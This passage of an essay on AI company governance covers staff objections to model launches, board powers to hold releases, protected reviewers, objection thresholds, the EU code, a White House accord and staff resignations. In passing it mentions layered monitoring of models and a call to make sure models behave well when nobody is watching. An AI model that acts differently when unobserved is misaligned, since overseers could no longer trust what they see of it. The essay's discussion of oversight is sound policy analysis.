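Someone also has to decide whether the objection is right, as managers at the nuclear regulator and NASA must. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that resolves concerns instead of only passing them on. She would offer each dissenter a surrogate who argues the case without revealing whose it is. This would protect many people, but not a researcher if nobody else ran the experiment behind the objection.

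Written answers take executives' time and can end up in court, as Meta's internal messages did. Lawyers may therefore advise executives to write as little as possible, and staff may get a stock reply thanking them for their concern. A director who took no part in the decision could send such replies back to the executives.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse for not answering an objection. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi praises Dario Amodei for responding directly and at length to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised how Anthropic handled a leaked draft bill. Employees who object to a launch deserve at least as full an answer as an outsider who criticises the company's lobbying.

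### A record for people who did not decide

Executives have more reason to take an objection seriously if people who aren't making the decision will read it. Anthropic's board and trustees already receive staff comments, but only after the two executives have decided. If they received the comments earlier, they could act before a launch.

A director who receives 300 pages of comments may read none of them, and a manager who summarises them may soften them, as reportedly happened with Google's Bard. Each objector could instead write a one-page summary that nobody else may edit. Some people will be less frank if they know the board will read what they write, so a company still needs informal conversations where people can raise tentative worries.

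### A board that can order a hold

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a launch. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, which reprints Delaware's conditions for letting the company restructure. The committee could therefore act on an objection even if no test result supports it.

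The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. But the chief executive or someone he designates still ordinarily makes the release decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee has to intervene to put a release on hold, and it is not publicly known to have done so.

Many directors sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Zico Kolter, the chair, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, are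 both off the company's board, although Christiano attends its meetings as a non-voting observer.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its trustees can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. Its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and control the choice of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on releases. Directors who wanted to delay a model could presumably threaten to replace the chief executive, but that would be a drastic step to take over one release.

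Directors usually know much less about a model than the executives they would overrule, so they will sometimes use this power to hold a release that should go ahead. They also depend on those executives for information, which is why they need to receive objections directly.

### A reviewer whom the chief executive can't remove

A full-time reviewer could give the directors an independent view. If the chief executive can dismiss her or set her pay, she has a reason to be careful about what she tells them, even if he never threatens her. The board could appoint her for a fixed term and keep the power to remove her for stated reasons, so that the company isn't stuck with someone incompetent.

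But a company can keep a reviewer in her job while denying her the resources to do it. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The company then closed the team and spread its work across other groups. A protected reviewer therefore also needs a guaranteed budget, computing power and access to the model.

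### How many uneasy testers should stop a launch?

In 2025 OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative signals alone, but didn't say how many testers would have to be worried. If nobody agrees on a number in advance, executives who want to launch can always say the testers' concerns are too weak to justify a block.

Suppose five testers try each update and judge it independently. As in the earlier example, 10% of updates are faulty, and each tester flags 40% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the results would be:

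| Flags needed to stop a launch | Faulty updates stopped (of 100) | Sound updates stopped (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92 | 369 |
| Two | 66 | 73 |
| Three | 32 | 8 |

Requiring two flags is the best of these rules if a wrong release is between about 2 and 11 times as harmful as a wrong hold. If it is more harmful than that, one flag should be enough to hold the release.

Managers could defeat a rule that requires a minimum number of objections by choosing testers who rarely object or by raising the number for an important launch. Testers who know the number might agree among themselves to reach it. To limit both problems, the company could fix the number and choose the testers before testing starts, then collect each tester's objections separately. Counting objections is the wrong method for severe risks, where one well-supported finding should be enough to stop a launch.

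### Publishing the disagreement

Executives have a good reason to answer an objection well if they know it will be published with the decision. Anthropic published its staff's criticism of its 2025 sabotage report, and the FDA publishes disagreements among its reviewers when it approves a drug.

If a company published internal objections, rivals, attackers and people suing the company would read them too. Staff may tone down what they write if they expect journalists to quote it, and managers may press for a consensus so that there is nothing to publish. Waiting some months before publishing and letting the objector check the text would reduce these problems. A company could at least publish how many people objected to each launch and how many objections it accepted, which would reveal few technical secrets.

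### What governments ask for

Governments have begun to set expectations for how AI companies organise release decisions, but they have paid less attention to staff objections. The European Commission says the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

The text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, separates the jobs of taking risks and checking them. A company can satisfy this part of the code with the following arrangement:

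- A board committee oversees how the company manages severe risks.
- The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create.
- Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors how those risks are managed.
- An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the system is adequate.

The company must also give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This duty might have helped Leike, though a company and its reviewers can easily disagree about what is appropriate.

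Companies that sign the code also promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The code lists possible signs of one, including staff who can challenge decisions, reporting channels that people use and that lead to action, and no retaliation against those who report systemic risks to the authorities on reasonable grounds. Another is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know where to do so. Such surveys could supply the missing evidence on whether staff trust their channels, especially if an outsider ran them and published the results. But the signs in the code are only examples, so a company that lacks one hasn't necessarily broken its promise.

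Companies must also keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. They don't have to keep this information in one place, so an official who asks after an accident may receive an account the company assembled with hindsight. The code also requires a company to describe whether and how outside input, apart from independent evaluations, affects its decisions to proceed with a model, but the company can answer that it has no process for using such input.

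The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

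Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee receive reports from the team and the auditor. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*.

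The companies have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team and hire the auditor, and aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Rule | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Objections before the decision | Staff can challenge decisions (an example, with no set time) | Not among the four layers |
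| A written answer | Reports lead to appropriate action (an example) | The internal team fixes faults in controls |
| A record for others | Key decisions, for the AI Office on request | Reports to a board committee |
| A board that can order a hold | A board committee oversees risk management | A board committee oversees the controls |
| A protected reviewer | An executive with no role in research or products | An external auditor, hired by the company |
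| A threshold for qualitative concerns | The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk | Not among the four layers |
| Published disagreement | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | Not among the four layers |

The accord could help an engineer who discovers a gap in monitoring, because finding such gaps is the new team's job. It offers much less to a tester who thinks the controls work as designed but the model is still unfit to release.

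The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. An agreement on how to hear staff objections would probably carry less legal risk than an agreement to delay models.

### Exit and voice

Formal rules are only one reason executives listen to their staff. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more to people they are afraid of losing. But actual departures can weaken voice, because the people who care most about the problem, and would have complained the loudest, often leave first.

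Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Standing critics at AI companies face the same danger. A critic is harder to discount if everyone expects them to resign over a serious enough mistake.

Employees who might resign over a launch have more influence when they act together. Suppose delaying the launch costs a company $50 million and losing a specialist costs $2 million. If one specialist has a 50% chance of resigning over the launch, the expected loss is $1 million, which the company can accept. With sixty such specialists, the expected loss is $60 million, so delaying is cheaper. But this calculation depends on how much the company needs the specialists, not on whether they are right about the model,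 so it is a poor guide to whether the company should launch.

### OpenAI in November 2023

Staff showed this power most clearly when they supported their chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. According to Transformer, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Microsoft had offered jobs to those who wanted to leave, so the threat to leave was believable. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

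The staff had financial reasons to want the company to survive, including a planned sale of employee shares that valued it at about $86 billion. Many probably also thought the dismissal was unfair, and the letter alone can't show which reason mattered more.

An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the crisis is not an example of staff defeating a safety hold. But it is strong evidence that a board will struggle to use its legal powers if nearly all of the company's staff refuse to cooperate. A board that orders an unpopular hold should be ready to explain it, and OpenAI's directors gave their staff very little explanation.

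Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, all known for their concerns about safety, appear not to have signed the letter, although Leike separately called on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by May 2024, and Transformer counted eight recent departures of safety-minded staff. Through these resignations and dismissals, OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to object to its next launch.

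The earlier exit of Dario Amodei and several colleagues from OpenAI, around 2021, had larger consequences. They founded Anthropic, where they could write their own rules, and it became a powerful competitor to OpenAI. Competition is one reason both companies want to launch quickly. People who leave also sometimes return with more authority. Christiano left OpenAI in the same period and now sits on the board of the foundation that controls it.

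### Letters and resignations in 2026

More than 1,300 AI company staff, including Amodei, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. The signers did not threaten to leave if their employers launched the next model, and an executive could sign without changing any release plans.

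Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His former colleagues had been saying much the same in private, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times, and one of them wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then spoke up under their own names, and some AI workers urged their executives to pause development. Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, so it is hard to accuse him of speaking out for money.

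Within days, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than the private discussions had, but its influence on either man is hard to judge. Both had warned about AI's dangers before, and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people. Neither statement committed a company to holding back a particular model.

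David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches. He resigned that autumn, after the company had dismissed the three safety researchers. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by Mint, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted them to develop new ways of ensuring that models behave well when nobody is watching, and to do so before building much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

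Robinson can now criticise the company more freely, but he no longer contributes to its safety reports. Readers cannot know whether his successor will insist on the same disclosures.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is trying to give workers a stronger voice without relying on resignations, and wants to help them hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the group in September and encouraged people who keep their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

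Such a group could help engineers coordinate a refusal to work on a launch. An engineer who refuses alone is easy to replace, so she and her colleagues may each wait for someone else to go first. A pledge that takes effect only once 100 colleagues have signed it would remove much of that risk. The coalition has not publicly announced such a pledge or claimed to have changed a release. After 2023, nobody can assume that organised staff will always favour caution.

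### The case against strong dissent rights

Giving staff more power to object also gives them more access to secrets. If each reader of a document has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 200 readers and 86% with 2,000. This is a good reason to limit who reads the most sensitive evidence, but a much weaker reason to stop those readers from objecting, since they already have the information. Ignoring their objections may even increase the risk of a leak, because it gives them more reason to take their concerns outside the company.

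Delay is another drawback, especially if a less careful rival launches first. Suppose a company loses $10 million for each day it waits and a wrong release would do $2 billion of damage. A two-day pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the wrong release. Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff trigger an emergency pause. To limit the delay, a company could have the pause end automatically after two days unless the board extended it. Staff could still prolong the delay by calling repeated pauses on the same grounds, so they should need new evidence to start another.

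Some people will object for the wrong reasons. A team might oppose a rival team's launch to get more computing power for its own project, and someone who thinks nobody should build frontier models could object to every release. Decision makers can recognise both kinds of objection more easily if they ask for a specific claim and the evidence that would settle it. Punishing people for mistaken objections would be a bad solution, because it would also silence those who are unsure but right. Executives have their own interests too, so the possibility of strategic objections isn't a reason to trust only their judgement.

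Under the one-flag rule, 80% of the updates that testers stopped would be sound, and executives might soon override flags without reading them. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, so more warnings alone would not necessarily have helped. A company needs someone with the time and authority to sort warnings. It could let a single objection trigger a quick check and reserve a full hold for objections that survive the check.

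A staff veto would give a few hundred engineers at an AI company control over a technology that affects everyone. The hardest problem is that they answer to nobody outside the company. The public didn't choose them, many own shares in their employer, and their values may differ from those of the people who would use the model or suffer from its mistakes.

The seven rules would let an employee make someone else review the evidence and decide, without giving staff a veto. Like employees, the chief executive who usually decides now has no public mandate. Sending the dispute to a board improves accountability a little, particularly at OpenAI, whose directors have obligations to two elected attorneys general. But directors still get their positions through the company's own structure. A public body that heard appeals before a launch would be better, but no US agency has that role.
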